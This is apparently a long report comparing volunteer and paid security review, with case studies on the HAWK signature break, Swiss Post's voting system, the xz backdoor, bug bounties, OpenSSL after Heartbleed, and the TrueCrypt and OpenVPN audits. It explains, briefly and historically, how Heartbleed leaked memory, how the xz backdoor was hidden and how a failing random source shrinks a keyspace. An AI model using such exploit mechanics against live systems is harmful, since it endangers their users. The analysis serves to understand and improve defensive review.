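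For HAWK-256, a small version meant for practice attacks, the expected work fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to break. Anthropic describes the attack as cutting HAWK's key strength in half, though the estimates for the larger versions fell by somewhat less. Qtonic Quantum (2026), a security company that followed the discussion on NIST's forum, reports that they fell from 2^150 to 2^108 for HAWK-512 and from 2^288 to 2^182 for HAWK-1024. Larger keys would have restored the intended security but removed most of HAWK's appeal, which was its small size and speed. Anthropic had told the designers about the attack in June, and they withdrew HAWK the day after publication.

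Anthropic's work on HAWK was volunteer review, since neither NIST nor HAWK's designers hired it. Anthropic bore the considerable cost itself and got a striking demonstration of its product. Its motive resembles an academic's wish for a good publication, and may make it just as selective about what it reviews. A company that wants attention has more reason to attack a well-known candidate than an obscure library.

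Two years of expert review had missed a serious weakness in HAWK, even though much of what an attacker needed was already in print. Saarinen notes that HAWK's designers knew most of the ingredients well. The human reviewers had not found a way to combine them. Ling wrote that earlier in the year his group had proposed another way to make the problem smaller, and that AI had outpaced it. In a draft dated 17 July, Qtonic Quantum also reports a weaker attack, found by a different route with an OpenAI model. The contest was therefore still attracting new reviewers when the flaw was found, but a standard adopted in June would have included it.

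### Swiss Post's voting system

Swiss Post, Switzerland's postal service, published the source code of a new internet voting system in early 2019 and invited people to attack a test version for cash rewards. The code was not open-source, and researchers had to register and accept conditions that limited what they could publish about flaws and when. Copies soon circulated outside the programme. Sarah Jamie Lewis, Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague studied the code without accepting those conditions and published their findings in March under the title *Ceci n'est pas une preuve* ("This is not a proof").

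The system passed encrypted votes through several servers, each of which shuffled and re-encrypted them so that nobody could connect a vote with a voter. Each server also had to produce a mathematical proof that it had not changed any votes. The proof was secure only if nobody knew how certain numbers used in it were related, but the code let a server generate those numbers in a way that revealed the relationship. Someone who controlled the server could then replace votes and still produce a proof that passed every check. Lewis, Pereira and Teague saw no sign that anyone had introduced the flaw deliberately.

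Two other researchers, Rolf Haenni and Thomas Haines, found the same problem independently, which is good evidence that publication had attracted competent readers rather than one lucky one. Later that month the researchers reported another flaw that also affected the version some cantons were already using, and Swiss Post suspended that version.

The flaws that volunteers found in the Swiss system had survived a certification process that depended on checks arranged by the operator. When Swiss Post redesigned the system, the Federal Chancellery commissioned its own independent experts rather than rely on volunteers alone. The experts, who included Pereira, Teague and Haines, examined the system in 2021. Volunteers had shown that the earlier checks were inadequate, but they had chosen what to read and had no duty to cover the rest or to return when the code changed. A government deciding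 whether to allow an election needs somebody to examine every important part by a certain date. Swiss Post also kept the system open to outside review by publishing the new code on easier terms and setting up a standing bounty.

### The xz backdoor

In March 2024 Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer and PostgreSQL developer, noticed that logins to a test machine were using too much processor time and taking about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to xz, a compression program included in most Linux systems, and found a backdoor that, on some systems, would have let anyone with the right key run commands on the machine. Someone using the name Jia Tan had spent more than two years making useful contributions to xz, become one of its maintainers and then added the backdoor to two releases.

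Freund published his discovery about five weeks after the first of these releases. By then the backdoor was in test versions of several Linux systems but had not reached the stable versions that most servers run. As in Raymond's account, he had a symptom to follow. Once he was suspicious, openness helped a great deal because he could trace the problem from one program into another without anyone's permission.

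Nobody is known to have found the backdoor by reviewing xz. Jia Tan had disguised most of it as test data and put the instructions that activated it only in the release package, so someone reading the project's main code would not have seen them. A more careful attacker might also have avoided the delay that led to its discovery.

A single lucky discovery cannot show how often such luck occurs. Suppose attackers had planted ten backdoors, each with a 10% chance of being noticed by accident. There would be a 65% chance of at least one being found, and the public would probably hear about one or two impressive catches but not the others. The news would have looked much the same if there had been only one backdoor and its discovery had been almost certain.

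### What bounties attract

Bounties pay volunteer reviewers but leave them free to choose what to review. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2017) studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne, a website that connects companies with bounty hunters. They found that a hunter's chance of finding another flaw in the same programme falls quickly with each one found, and that rewards do not rise fast enough to make up for it. Hunters therefore tend to move to newly opened programmes, where easy flaws remain.

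Suppose a hunter finds a first $500 flaw in ten hours, and each later one takes twice as long as the one before. The hunter's pay drops from $50 an hour to $25 and then to $12.50. If a new programme offers $50 an hour again, the hunter should leave after the first find, however many flaws remain. To keep this hunter, the owner would have to double the reward each time. Maillart and colleagues recommend attracting many different hunters instead, since someone new may easily spot what the last one could not. This recommendation fits the steady flow of newcomers that Alexopoulos and colleagues found in Mozilla and Linux.

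For *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem*, Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023) asked 56 bug hunters which factors might matter to them, had 159 rate the importance of those factors, and interviewed 24. The most important benefits were rewards and opportunities to learn, and reputation was among the least important motives. Scope, meaning which systems a programme allows people to test, did most to distinguish programmes. The worst problems concerned communication, such as owners who did not reply or who disputed a report. Credit alone may therefore not be enough for a freelance hunter, though it may be for an academic, whose employer rewards publications.

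Bounties also attract people who have found nothing. The maintainers of curl, a program that transfers data over the internet and runs on billions of devices, opened a bounty in 2019. It paid out more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, a very good return compared with most security spending. But Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, said that the share of reports that described a real vulnerability fell from more than 15% to less than 5% in 2025, as people sent in plausible but worthless reports, many written with AI. The average number of reports the maintainers had to read to find one vulnerability therefore rose from fewer than seven to more than 20.

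Curl ended its bounty at the end of January 2026 but continued to accept vulnerability reports. Stenberg hoped that ending the payments would remove the reason to send careless reports. A project pays no reward for a wrong report, but someone still has to triage it, and for curl that work had become too much.

### Conditions for unpaid review

These cases suggest that volunteer review works better when reviewers have something to test, a reward and legal permission, and when the owner responds. Most of the cases are successes, so they cannot show how often review fails under the same conditions.

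Outsiders need something they can test and a way to prove they have broken it. Anthropic's researchers could check the HAWK attack by running it and seeing whether it recovered the key. They couldn't do this with an attack that Claude found on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, because it was far too slow to run. Claude took a week to find that attack, and two researchers took nearly a month to verify it. Small practice versions help because outsiders can use them to demonstrate an attack that would take too long to run at full size.

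Credit or a prize gives people a reason to begin, but the reward has to suit the reviewer. A prize may be unnecessary once the test exists. In 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in the United Arab Emirates, offered cash for breaking a series of keys for variants of McEliece, an older encryption scheme. Saarinen broke five of the harder ones in 2026, about two years after the prizes had expired. Three of them took a few minutes each on a laptop. He estimated that the five would once have earned him $50,000. Freund needed no prize because he was trying to solve a problem of his own. Guido Vranken also reviewed OpenVPN without pay.

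Legal permission makes more people willing to review code. It isn't essential, since Lewis, Pereira and Teague reviewed Swiss Post's code without agreeing to its terms, but a researcher whose university worries about lawsuits might have stayed away. An open-source licence solves most of this problem by letting anyone run and attack their own copy of the code, though it doesn't permit attacks on someone else's server.

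The owner also has to respond. NIST's contests put pressure on designers to do so, because they can lose their place if they leave an attack unanswered. *Round 2 (Additional Signatures) OFFICIAL COMMENT* (Le, 2026) reported an attack that weakened 8 of the 11 proposed versions of a scheme called SNOVA, but NIST still let it advance, with an opportunity to revise the design. When SIKE was broken, Jao, one of the inventors of the underlying method, publicly called the result "legitimate, and very impressive" within days (*Key recovery attack on SIDH*, 2022). Rainbow's inventors later worked with the man who broke it. NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* lists Ding, Schmidt and Beullens together on the team behind another candidate, UOV. Without an adequate response, a known flaw can persist. Swiss Post admitted in 2019 that the flaw in the shuffling proof had come to light two years earlier,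 and that its supplier had not fully corrected it.

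## OpenSSL before and after it was funded

Heartbleed made the neglected OpenSSL project well known within days, and its largest users began paying for its upkeep within weeks. Because the attention and money arrived so close together, their effects are hard to separate. But OpenSSL publishes who found each flaw, and those credits show that the people who received the money found few of them.

### Before April 2014

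OpenSSL protected traffic to a large share of the world's websites and came with over a billion Android phones and tablets. According to *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (Walden, 2020), the project had no full-time developers, about $2,000 a year in donations and almost 1,500 open issues. It also had no release plan and no policy for handling vulnerabilities. In their slides, *OpenSSL after HeartBleed* (2016), team members Tim Hudson and Rich Salz recalled that there had been two main developers, both overworked, and that the code was hard for outsiders to understand.

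Besides the $2,000, the project had income from contracts. Steve Marquess, who handled its money, explained in an essay reproduced by Zeus News that the team earned most of its revenue this way, at $250 an hour. One developer, Stephen Henson, had no other job and lived on this work. The team had about $100,000 of signed contracts that nobody had time to carry out.

With a few exceptions, those contracts paid for specific jobs, not for code review or general maintenance. Many customers wanted a FIPS 140 certificate, which vendors need to sell encryption products to the US government. Marquess thought the certification work did nothing for OpenSSL's overall quality and took time away from improving it. The customers were behaving like the firms in the free-rider example.

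### Heartbleed

Heartbleed was a mistake in OpenSSL's handling of heartbeats, short messages that one computer sends another to check that an encrypted connection is still alive. Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues describe how it worked in *The Matter of Heartbleed*. A heartbeat contains some data and a two-byte number that gives the length of the data. The receiving computer must send the same data back. OpenSSL used the stated length to decide how much to send, without checking how much had arrived.

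An attacker could send a heartbeat containing the word "cat" and give its length as 60,000 bytes. The server would send back "cat" followed by the next 59,997 bytes in its memory, which might include other users' passwords or the secret key that protects the whole site. Each heartbeat could extract about 64 kilobytes, and the attacker could send as many as he liked. The patch discards any heartbeat whose stated length is greater than its real one.

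Schneier writes in *The Human Side of Heartbleed* that an unpaid contributor, then a graduate student in Germany, wrote the code containing the Heartbleed flaw in 2011, and a British consultant approved it. The code entered OpenSSL's public code base on 31 December 2011 and a released version the following March. Neel Mehta of Google found the flaw on 21 March 2014, and the security firm Codenomicon found it independently 12 days later. The code had been public for 27 months when OpenSSL announced the flaw on 7 April. Durumeric and colleagues estimate that 24–55% of popular websites using encryption were exposed at first. They found no sign of earlier attacks in traffic records from four sites, but attempts to exploit the flaw began within a day of the announcement.

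Accounts differ on whether anyone had looked at the code. Schneier wrote that none of the thousands of large companies using OpenSSL reviewed it after its release. Hudson and Salz wrote that outside auditors, the security teams of major users and every existing code analysis tool had missed the flaw. Marquess pointed out that academics had studied OpenSSL closely for years and that any of them would have been proud to find it. Nobody seems to have recorded who read the heartbeat code, so it is impossible to say how many people read it without noticing the flaw and how many never read that part.

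Heartbleed caused no symptoms in normal use, because ordinary heartbeat requests state the true length of their data. The crowd of users in Raymond's argument therefore had nothing to report. The reviewers who found it, at Google and Codenomicon, were volunteers in the sense that OpenSSL did not pay them. Google, which had a great deal at stake, patched its own servers on the day Mehta found the flaw and told OpenSSL 11 days later.

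### The Core Infrastructure Initiative

About 200 people donated a total of roughly $9,000 to OpenSSL in the week before Marquess wrote his essay. At the team's consulting rate, that would have bought 36 hours of work. Marquess argued that companies and governments should pay instead, and that OpenSSL needed at least six full-time people.

On 24 April the Linux Foundation announced the Core Infrastructure Initiative (CII), a fund for important open-source projects that were short of money. Each founding company pledged $100,000 a year for three years. The Los Angeles Times' *After Heartbleed, tech giants team up to fund open-source projects* (2014) refers to a dozen companies, but Digital Trends' *Facebook, Microsoft, Google, and peers pledge support for OpenSSL* names thirteen, which matches the $3.9 million CII had secured. Five more companies joined in May. According to eWeek's *Linux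 Foundation’s CII Funds Efforts to Prevent the Next Heartbleed* (2014), the total was by then $5.4 million, which equals eighteen such pledges.

A shared fund like the Core Infrastructure Initiative (CII) can overcome free riding, but CII started only after Heartbleed, and the thousands of companies that did not join benefited just as much as its members.

CII chose OpenSSL as one of its first three projects, and the Linux Foundation (2014) announced that CII would pay for two full-time developers and an audit by the non-profit Open Crypto Audit Project (OCAP). The developers were Henson and Andy Polyakov, and the funding lasted three years, according to OpenSSL (2023). Henson already worked on OpenSSL for a living, so CII's funding mainly freed him from consulting. Other donations paid for two more developers. CII also supported the team's first in-person meeting, where members drafted a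 release strategy, a security policy and rules on coding style. CII did not disclose how much it spent on OpenSSL, so outsiders cannot calculate a cost per flaw.

Others thought the code was beyond repair, or at least that someone else should repair it. The developers of the OpenBSD operating system started a rival version called LibreSSL, and Google started another called BoringSSL. The LibreSSL developers were already reviewing the old code when CII announced its audit. In *Linux Foundation OpenSSL audit*, a message to a public security list, mancha (2014) urged OCAP to learn from that review and asked CII about OpenBSD's outstanding request for money.

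### What Walden measured

Walden studied OpenSSL's code, change history and published vulnerabilities up to the end of 2019. He also interviewed Salz, the only team member who responded to his requests. His main results on vulnerabilities follow.

| | Before Heartbleed | 2014–2016 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | 64 | 91 | 22 |
| Average per year | 4.00 | 30.33 | 7.33 |
| Mean severity (out of 10) | 5.63 | 5.25 | 4.18 |

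The periods do not divide exactly at Heartbleed. The 91 flaws appear to include Heartbleed and two others from earlier in 2014, which would explain why Walden also gives totals of 66 before Heartbleed and 110 after it.

Walden found that only five of the 91 flaws were in code written after Heartbleed. That count may be too low, because OpenSSL's list includes four flaws introduced by later patches and another five that affected only version 1.1.0, released in August 2016. But most of the 91 were clearly old, and some had been in public code for many years before people looked harder and found them. A member of the team wrote in OpenSSL (2015) that "too many bugs are still being found in old code".

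Part of the increase may also come from better records. The team adopted a security policy in September 2014 and set out to list every vulnerability publicly, whereas its predecessors had probably fixed many without announcing them.

The fall in reported vulnerabilities after 2016 is more encouraging, although the number only returned to about its level shortly before Heartbleed. In the four years before Heartbleed, people reported 7.0 vulnerabilities a year, with a mean severity of 5.45. In 2017–2019 they reported 7.33 a year, with a mean severity of 4.18. By then, machines were testing the code continuously and every change needed two reviewers. If more searching found about the same number of flaws, and milder ones, the code had probably improved. The evidence would be stronger if anyone had measured how hard people were searching.

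To find out how the code itself changed, Walden used a method called regression discontinuity. It fits one straight line to the months before a cutoff date and another to the months after. A sudden jump between the lines, or a change in their slope, suggests that something happened at the cutoff. The equation is

y = α + τD + β₁(t − c) + β₂D(t − c) + ε

Here y is the quantity measured in month t, and c is the cutoff. D is 0 before the cutoff and 1 from then on, so the second line applies only from the cutoff onward. The first line reaches the level α at the cutoff and rises by β₁ a month. τ is the size of the jump, β₂ is the change in slope, and ε is the part of y that the lines don't explain.

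Cyclomatic complexity is roughly the number of separate routes through a piece of code, and more routes mean more cases for a reviewer to consider. Walden estimated α at 8.49, τ at −0.62, β₁ at 0.005 and β₂ at −0.044. On the old trend, average complexity a year after the cutoff would have been 8.49 + 12 × 0.005, or 8.55. On the new trend, it was 8.49 − 0.62 + 12 × (0.005 − 0.044), or 7.40. The method treats the difference, about 13%, as the effect of whatever changed at the cutoff.

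He used April 2014 as the cutoff for the project's activity and February 2015 for the code, because the team had spent the months in between recruiting and planning.

| Measure | Cutoff | Just before | Just after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to the code per month | April 2014 | 46 | 169 |
| People contributing changes per month | April 2014 | 7 | 21 |
| Size of the code, in statements | February 2015 | 113,341 | 101,081 |
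| Average cyclomatic complexity | February 2015 | 8.49 | 7.87 |
| Deepest nesting of one block of code inside others | February 2015 | 13 | 7 |

In the 16 years before Heartbleed, 51 people contributed changes to OpenSSL, and 554 did in the five and a half years after it. About 60% of the 554 contributed only once, so the number of people who knew the code well grew much less. The number of automated tests rose from 42 in the version that was current when Heartbleed was disclosed to 152 in version 1.1.1.

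Some of these changes matter more to security than others. The sharp drop in nesting came in February 2015, the month the team reformatted all the code to a common style. Reformatting makes flaws easier to see but doesn't remove them. Over about two years, the developers also deleted 315 source files, including support for obsolete systems and insecure old protocols, which removed any flaws in that code.

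### Who found the flaws

OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities* now lists 89 entries for 2014–2016, two fewer than Walden counted. Nearly all name the finder, and many also give the finder's employer. The table sorts the entries by finder and shows how many of them OpenSSL rated high or critical under the policy it adopted in September 2014. One flaw appears twice in the table because Google and OpenSSL share credit for finding it.

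| Finder | Flaws | Rated high or critical |
|---|---|---|
| Google, including BoringSSL | 21 | 4 |
| Universities and research institutes, where named | 9 | 2 |
| Qihoo 360 | 8 | 1 |
| OpenSSL's own team | 8 | 0 |
| Guido Vranken, an independent researcher | 6 | 0 |
| OCAP's auditors | 1 | 0 |
| Others, or nobody named | 37 | 4 |

People whom CII paid to work on OpenSSL found three of the 89 flaws, two by Henson and one by the auditors. Matt Caswell, another funded developer, found two more, bringing the total to five. Outsiders found all eleven of the most serious flaws, including one credited to the LibreSSL project. OpenSSL did not pay them, though some may have received a reward from the Internet Bug Bounty, which had paid a little over $31,000 for OpenSSL flaws by about 2020.

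This is strong evidence for volunteer review, with two qualifications. First, many of these volunteers were employed by companies that relied on OpenSSL or sold security research. Google's engineers alone found almost a quarter of the flaws, and Google was maintaining its own version of the same code. Second, most of the flaws were old, and outsiders had not found them until Heartbleed made OpenSSL famous. Hudson said in 2016 that everyone was now analysing the code to find the next Heartbleed, according to bubbva's notes, *Tim Hudson, Cryptsoft* (2016). Caswell gave SecurityWeek the same explanation for the number of serious flaws in 2015 and 2016 (*Evolution of OpenSSL Security After Heartbleed*).

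The dates support them. OpenSSL disclosed nine flaws at once in August 2014, before the audit had begun and six months before the main clean-up of the code. People at Google had found six of them.

Outsiders also caught some new mistakes quickly. On 22 September 2016 OpenSSL released a patch for a minor flaw, but the patch introduced a critical one that might have let an attacker run code on the victim's machine. Robert Święcki of Google found it, and OpenSSL corrected it four days after the faulty patch. The code had been just as public during the more than two years that Heartbleed lasted, so the faster discovery was due to somebody competent now examining it.

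### What the audits added

OCAP's auditors examined the development version of OpenSSL in two phases during 2015. They concentrated first on the code that handles certificates and very large numbers, and then on the code that sets up encrypted connections. In *The OpenSSL 1.1 Audit*, White (2016) reports that they also ran automated tests on the certificate code for 228 hours, feeding one function more than 28 million inputs without a crash. In the more productive second phase, they found two faults that might have let an attacker run code and two that might have let an attacker disable a program.

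Only one finding became a CVE credited to the auditors. It was a low-severity flaw in DTLS, a variant of the usual encryption protocol. White had listed DTLS among the audit's lower priorities. OpenSSL (2016) reported that the audit found nothing above low severity in any released version.

A count of CVEs understates the value of this audit, however. The team had asked for a review of unreleased code so that it could fix flaws before release, and OpenSSL does not give CVE numbers to flaws that never reach a release. The auditors also recommended regular fuzzing and a safer way of building messages, and the team adopted both. According to Walden, only 16 of 177 OpenSSL vulnerability reports up to 2019 name the technique that found the flaw, and all 16 name fuzzing. With so few reports naming a technique, this does not prove that fuzzing found more flaws than reading the code did, but it suggests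 that the auditors' advice was worth more than the one CVE they found.

In 2016 Vranken and Shi Lei of Qihoo 360 each reported a low-severity flaw in the large-number code, which the auditors had reviewed by hand. Both flaws affected versions already in use, so the auditors very probably read the code that contained them and missed them.

The second audit covered version 1.1.1, which added a rewritten random number generator and TLS 1.3, a new version of the encryption protocol. The Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), a non-profit that arranges audits of open-source software, hired the security company Quarkslab. Two engineers spent a total of 60 working days on those parts and two smaller ones, according to Quarkslab (2019). They found two ways a malicious server could crash a program that connected to it. OpenSSL fixed both before the release.

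OSTIF considered the random number generator so important that it paid for a separate review. Encryption keys are only as secret as the random numbers behind them. *Audit of OpenSSL’s randomness generation* (Aumasson and Vennard, 2018) reports that two reviewers spent about 18 hours on roughly 3,000 lines of code and warned that they had probably missed bugs.

A year after the release, OpenSSL announced a flaw in this random number generator. When a program splits into two copies, each copy needs different random numbers, or both may generate the same secrets. The new generator had a safeguard against this, but it was not used by default. OpenSSL rated the flaw low because another feature made identical numbers unlikely. Two commissioned reviews of the generator had missed the flaw, unless it entered the code in the last weeks before release. Caswell, a developer paid by the project, found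 it.

OSTIF arranged another audit, this one by the company Trail of Bits, and OpenSSL (2024) published the results. AI tools have since found more flaws that all these reviewers had missed in old OpenSSL code.

### How much was due to the money

Walden set out to measure the effect of Heartbleed, so his results don't isolate the effect of funding. Regression discontinuity is reliable only if nothing else important changed at the cutoff. He searched the project's messages and announcements for other events that might have interfered, but the most plausible explanations besides funding were all consequences of Heartbleed. Researchers started hunting for flaws, two groups set up competing versions of OpenSSL, and companies lent their engineers, all within a few months of CII's first payments.

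The February 2015 cutoff is another weakness, because Walden first picked it by looking at where the graphs jumped. A cutoff picked this way is likely to show a large jump, and the usual significance tests do not account for how it was picked. The risk is limited here because OpenSSL's own announcement confirms that the team reformatted the code that month. The April 2014 cutoff does not have this problem, since the date of Heartbleed fixed it in advance.

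Activity began to rise immediately after Heartbleed, before CII named OpenSSL as one of its projects. Some of the most useful changes also came from people whom CII did not pay. Salz worked for Akamai, which delivers web traffic and had good reason to want OpenSSL secure. He joined a couple of months after Heartbleed and helped introduce automatic testing of every change and a public system for proposing corrections.

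So the funding probably did little to find the flaws of 2014–2016. It more likely helped by giving the project enough people to deal with them. In 2014 OpenSSL had almost 1,500 open issues and two overworked developers, who would have struggled to handle 30 vulnerabilities a year as well as all the new contributors. A year into the new security policy, the team reported that it had released fixes for all its high-severity flaws in well under a month. In their 2016 talk, Hudson and Salz said the team had already closed 972 issues that year.

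Another sign that OpenSSL's developers had been short of time is a gap in their mentions of Coverity, a program that scans code for likely mistakes. They mentioned its results in their change records until January 2009, and then not again until May 2014, a month after Heartbleed. The scanner existed throughout those five years, but somebody had to read the results and act on them.

A better test would compare OpenSSL with a similar library that received only the publicity or only the money, but no such library is available. LibreSSL shared the publicity, but it started from OpenSSL's code and took that code in a different direction, and its developers were already experienced in security.

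The end of CII's funding was the nearest thing to a second experiment. Caswell told SecurityWeek that nearly all the initial funding had ended and that stable finances remained a challenge. Most of the improvements lasted at least until the end of 2019, when Walden's data stop. The code was still becoming less complex, and the testing and review continued. Contributors made 469 changes to the main version of the code in 2013 and more than 1,800 in 2019. Two people were still working on OpenSSL full-time, and some companies were contributing their employees' hours.

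OpenSSL then returned to selling contracts, with more success than before. By August 2023 it had just over 70, and it reported that the contracts paid for eight people to work full-time on engineering, management and administration. Customers were buying technical help, security fixes for old versions and easier certification under their own names. As before, they were paying for things they could not get for free, but this time enough money was left over to maintain the shared code.

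## What commissioned audits found and missed: TrueCrypt, VeraCrypt and OpenVPN

So many people were examining OpenSSL after Heartbleed that it is hard to separate its auditors' contribution from everyone else's. The audits of TrueCrypt, which encrypted disks, and OpenVPN, which encrypts network connections, are easier to judge. In both cases, outsiders nobody had hired later found serious flaws in code the auditors had examined.

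### TrueCrypt before its audit

TrueCrypt was a free program that encrypted a whole disk, part of a disk, or a single file that the user could open like a disk. Each encrypted volume began with a short header containing the master key for the rest, and the user's password unlocked the header. A thief who took a switched-off laptop could not read the data without the password.

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, wrote in *Truecrypt report* and earlier posts on his blog, Cryptography Engineering, that people used TrueCrypt to protect company secrets and private information. The security writer Bruce Schneier used it on the offline laptop where he read leaked documents from the US National Security Agency (NSA).

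Nobody knew who had written TrueCrypt, which mattered more after September 2013, when newspapers reported from leaked documents that the NSA was tampering with encryption products. Matthew Green stressed that he knew of no fault in TrueCrypt, but a popular program by unknown authors was an obvious target. Anyone could read its source code, although its licence may not have met the usual definition of open source. But most users downloaded a ready-made Windows program and could not tell whether the authors had built it from the published code.

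Volunteers had already examined both the code and the Windows program. In 2011 the team behind Ubuntu Privacy Remix, a privacy-focused version of Linux, published an analysis of TrueCrypt 7.0a. They found that the Linux and Windows versions filled the last 65,024 bytes of the header differently. On Linux, a user who unlocked a volume could confirm that this space held only encrypted zeros. On Windows it held random values, which would look the same as a second copy of the master key encrypted with a password known to TrueCrypt's developers. The team read the source code and established that it stored no such copy, but they could not rule out that the developers had built the Windows program from different code.

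Xavier de Carné de Carnavalet, a graduate student at Concordia University in Montreal, largely settled that question for version 7.1a in October 2013. He found the old tools TrueCrypt's developers had used, built the Windows program from the published source, and compared the result with the official program. The remaining differences were harmless, such as build dates and digital signatures. Any backdoor would therefore have to be in the published code.

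### The crowdfunded audit

Green and Kenneth White, a security engineer, appealed that same month for money to fund a lawyer's review of the licence, a reliable way for anyone to reproduce the official program, rewards for people who found flaws, and a professional audit of all the code. According to Cryptography Engineering, 1,434 people from more than 90 countries soon gave $62,104 and 32.6 bitcoins, or about $43 each excluding the bitcoins. The appeal raised money for a shared need, which the 1,000 firms in the free-rider example could not do separately, and it did so before any disaster had occurred.

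Green later put the total at more than $70,000. This is only a rough guide to the audit's cost, because the US government-funded Open Technology Fund also donated a substantial amount of evaluation time. Green and White set up the Open Crypto Audit Project (OCAP) to manage the money, and OCAP later audited OpenSSL as well.

Two engineers from the security company iSEC Partners carried out the first phase, which was due to start in January 2014 and ended on 14 February. *Open Crypto Audit Project TrueCrypt Security Assessment* (Junestam and Guigo, 2014) describes their review of the Windows driver, the part of TrueCrypt that runs with the operating system's full privileges, and the code that starts an encrypted Windows computer. They left the cryptography for later. They found 11 issues (four medium, four low and three informational) and saw no sign of a backdoor. They also thought the code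 fell short of the expected standard and was hard to review.

One medium-severity issue concerned password guessing. TrueCrypt turned a password into a key by repeating a calculation 1,000 or 2,000 times, which slows an attacker who must repeat it for every guess. Junestam and Guigo considered this too few to protect even moderately complex passwords. VeraCrypt, a successor built from TrueCrypt's code, typically repeats it 500,000 times, so each guess takes up to 500 times as much computation.

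In May 2014, TrueCrypt's developers quit and replaced their website with a warning that the program might contain unfixed security problems, without naming any. Green and White had planned a volunteer review of the cryptography, led by the security researcher Thomas Ptacek, and now had to decide whether an abandoned program was still worth the effort. Several groups were building successors from version 7.1a, so faults in it still mattered. Green and White dropped the volunteer review and hired NCC Group, iSEC's parent company, accepting a flexible start date in return for a lower price.

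*Open Crypto Audit Project TrueCrypt Cryptographic Review* (Balducci, Devlin and Ritter, March 2015) reported four issues, two of high severity, one of low severity and one whose severity the auditors could not determine. None completely defeated the encryption in ordinary use. One of the high-severity issues might have let an attacker who could run code on the user's computer work out an encryption key from small differences in timing.

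The low-rated issue concerned keyfiles, one or more files that TrueCrypt let users require in addition to a password. TrueCrypt combined them so weakly that an attacker who supplied one keyfile could cancel out the others. After documenting this, Balducci and colleagues learned that volunteers on the Ubuntu Privacy Remix team had reported the same weakness in 2011. The donors had paid for the rediscovery of a flaw that TrueCrypt's developers had not fixed.

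### A fault in the random numbers

The most serious finding concerned the random numbers TrueCrypt used to make a volume's master key. On Windows, it mixed data from many sources, the best of which was the operating system's own random number generator. To use that generator, a program must first open a session with Windows' cryptographic service. TrueCrypt requested a session with key storage, which it did not need. Under some settings that companies impose on staff computers, Windows cannot provide that storage, so the request fails.

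TrueCrypt should then have stopped with an error message, but it carried on without telling the user and made the key from the remaining sources, such as the time since Windows started, the position of the mouse, and statistics about memory and disks. These sources are easier to predict. TrueCrypt mixed them with a hash function, whose output looks random but is no harder to guess than the input.

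Suppose an attacker can narrow the input to 2^40 possibilities, or about 1.1 trillion. The master key will still be 256 bits long, but it can have only 2^40 values. A computer that tests a million a second will get through them all in 13 days. A strong password won't help, because the attacker is guessing the master key directly.

The true number of possibilities may be far higher. Cryptography Engineering called such failures extremely rare and said the other sources were probably good enough. The auditors recommended that the software request a session without key storage and stop if the request failed.

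This finding is a good argument for hiring specialists. The fault caused no crash and appeared only under unusual settings, so ordinary users would not have noticed it. To find it, a reviewer had to know how the Windows function behaves and then check what TrueCrypt did when the function failed.

### What the auditors could not establish

Neither team read all of TrueCrypt. Both excluded hidden volumes, which let someone forced to reveal a password give up a decoy and keep the real data secret. For some of the users in most danger, hidden volumes may have been the most important part of the program. Balducci and colleagues also listed three areas that needed more study than their time allowed, including how the program handles errors as it moves from one step to the next.

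The auditors did not check that the official program matched the source code. Junestam and Guigo tested both the official program and their own build, but did not try to reproduce the official one. They noted that Carné de Carnavalet's method for doing so required a compiler from 1993. The best evidence on what most users were running therefore came from his unpaid work.

The auditors also could not prove that nobody had planted a flaw. A careful saboteur would make a flaw look like a mistake, and a key generator that fails silently would fit that description. Junestam and Guigo thought the flaws they had found were accidental, and nothing has emerged to suggest otherwise. Finding no evidence of a backdoor in selected parts of the code is reassuring, but less so than many people who read the news coverage may have supposed.

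### After the audit

In September 2015 James Forshaw of Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, disclosed two more flaws in TrueCrypt's Windows driver. One let an ordinary program change which disk Windows treated as drive C, so an attacker who could already run programs on the computer could make Windows run one with full privileges. The other let one user inspect, and possibly tamper with, encrypted volumes that another user had opened.

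Forshaw's drive-letter flaw was within the audit's scope, which included the Windows driver and, specifically, ways for a local user to gain the operating system's privileges. Junestam and Guigo found several other faults in that driver but missed this one. Forshaw had long specialised in flaws of this kind, so he may have known better where to look. His work counts as volunteer review, though Google paid his salary.

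Neither flaw helps a thief read a switched-off disk. VeraCrypt's developer fixed both, but nobody was left to fix TrueCrypt itself.

That November, the German government's information security agency, the BSI, published a study of TrueCrypt that it had commissioned from the Fraunhofer Institute for Secure Information Technology. The researchers found further coding mistakes. They concluded that TrueCrypt still protected data well on a device that was switched off, but offered little protection once an attacker had access to a running computer with the volume open.

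The BSI already had a detailed analysis from 2010 but kept it to itself until 2019, when it became public after a freedom of information request. Green and White's donors may therefore have paid for some work a government had already done. A commissioned review helps other users only if somebody publishes it or fixes the problems it found.

In 2016 OSTIF, the non-profit that arranged some of OpenSSL's audits, hired Quarkslab to examine VeraCrypt. Two engineers spent 32 working days on it and reported eight critical problems, three medium ones and 15 minor or informational ones. Some of the worst were in code that VeraCrypt's developers had added since the split from TrueCrypt, so no audit of TrueCrypt could have found them. For example, a new startup program could leave the user's password in memory.

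Quarkslab's engineers also checked the findings of the two TrueCrypt audits and found that VeraCrypt's developers had fixed most of the problems. The developers had not fixed the keyfile weakness, which volunteers had first reported five years earlier, because a fix would have broken compatibility with TrueCrypt volumes.

### Two audits of OpenVPN

OpenVPN creates an encrypted connection between a computer and a remote network. It is written in C, a language that makes programmers reserve and release memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so are a common cause of vulnerabilities.

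Two teams examined OpenVPN 2.4 in overlapping periods. Private Internet Access, a VPN company, hired Green's consulting firm to review it from December 2016 to February 2017. The company's *OpenVPN 2.4 Evaluation Summary and Report* (2017) says that Green's team read the code, ran automated tools and found no major vulnerabilities. OSTIF meanwhile raised money for a second audit. Its target was $71,000, according to Perfect Privacy, another VPN company. Quarkslab's *Security assessment of OpenVPN* reports that three engineers spent a combined 50 working days on this audit between 15 February and 7 April 2017.

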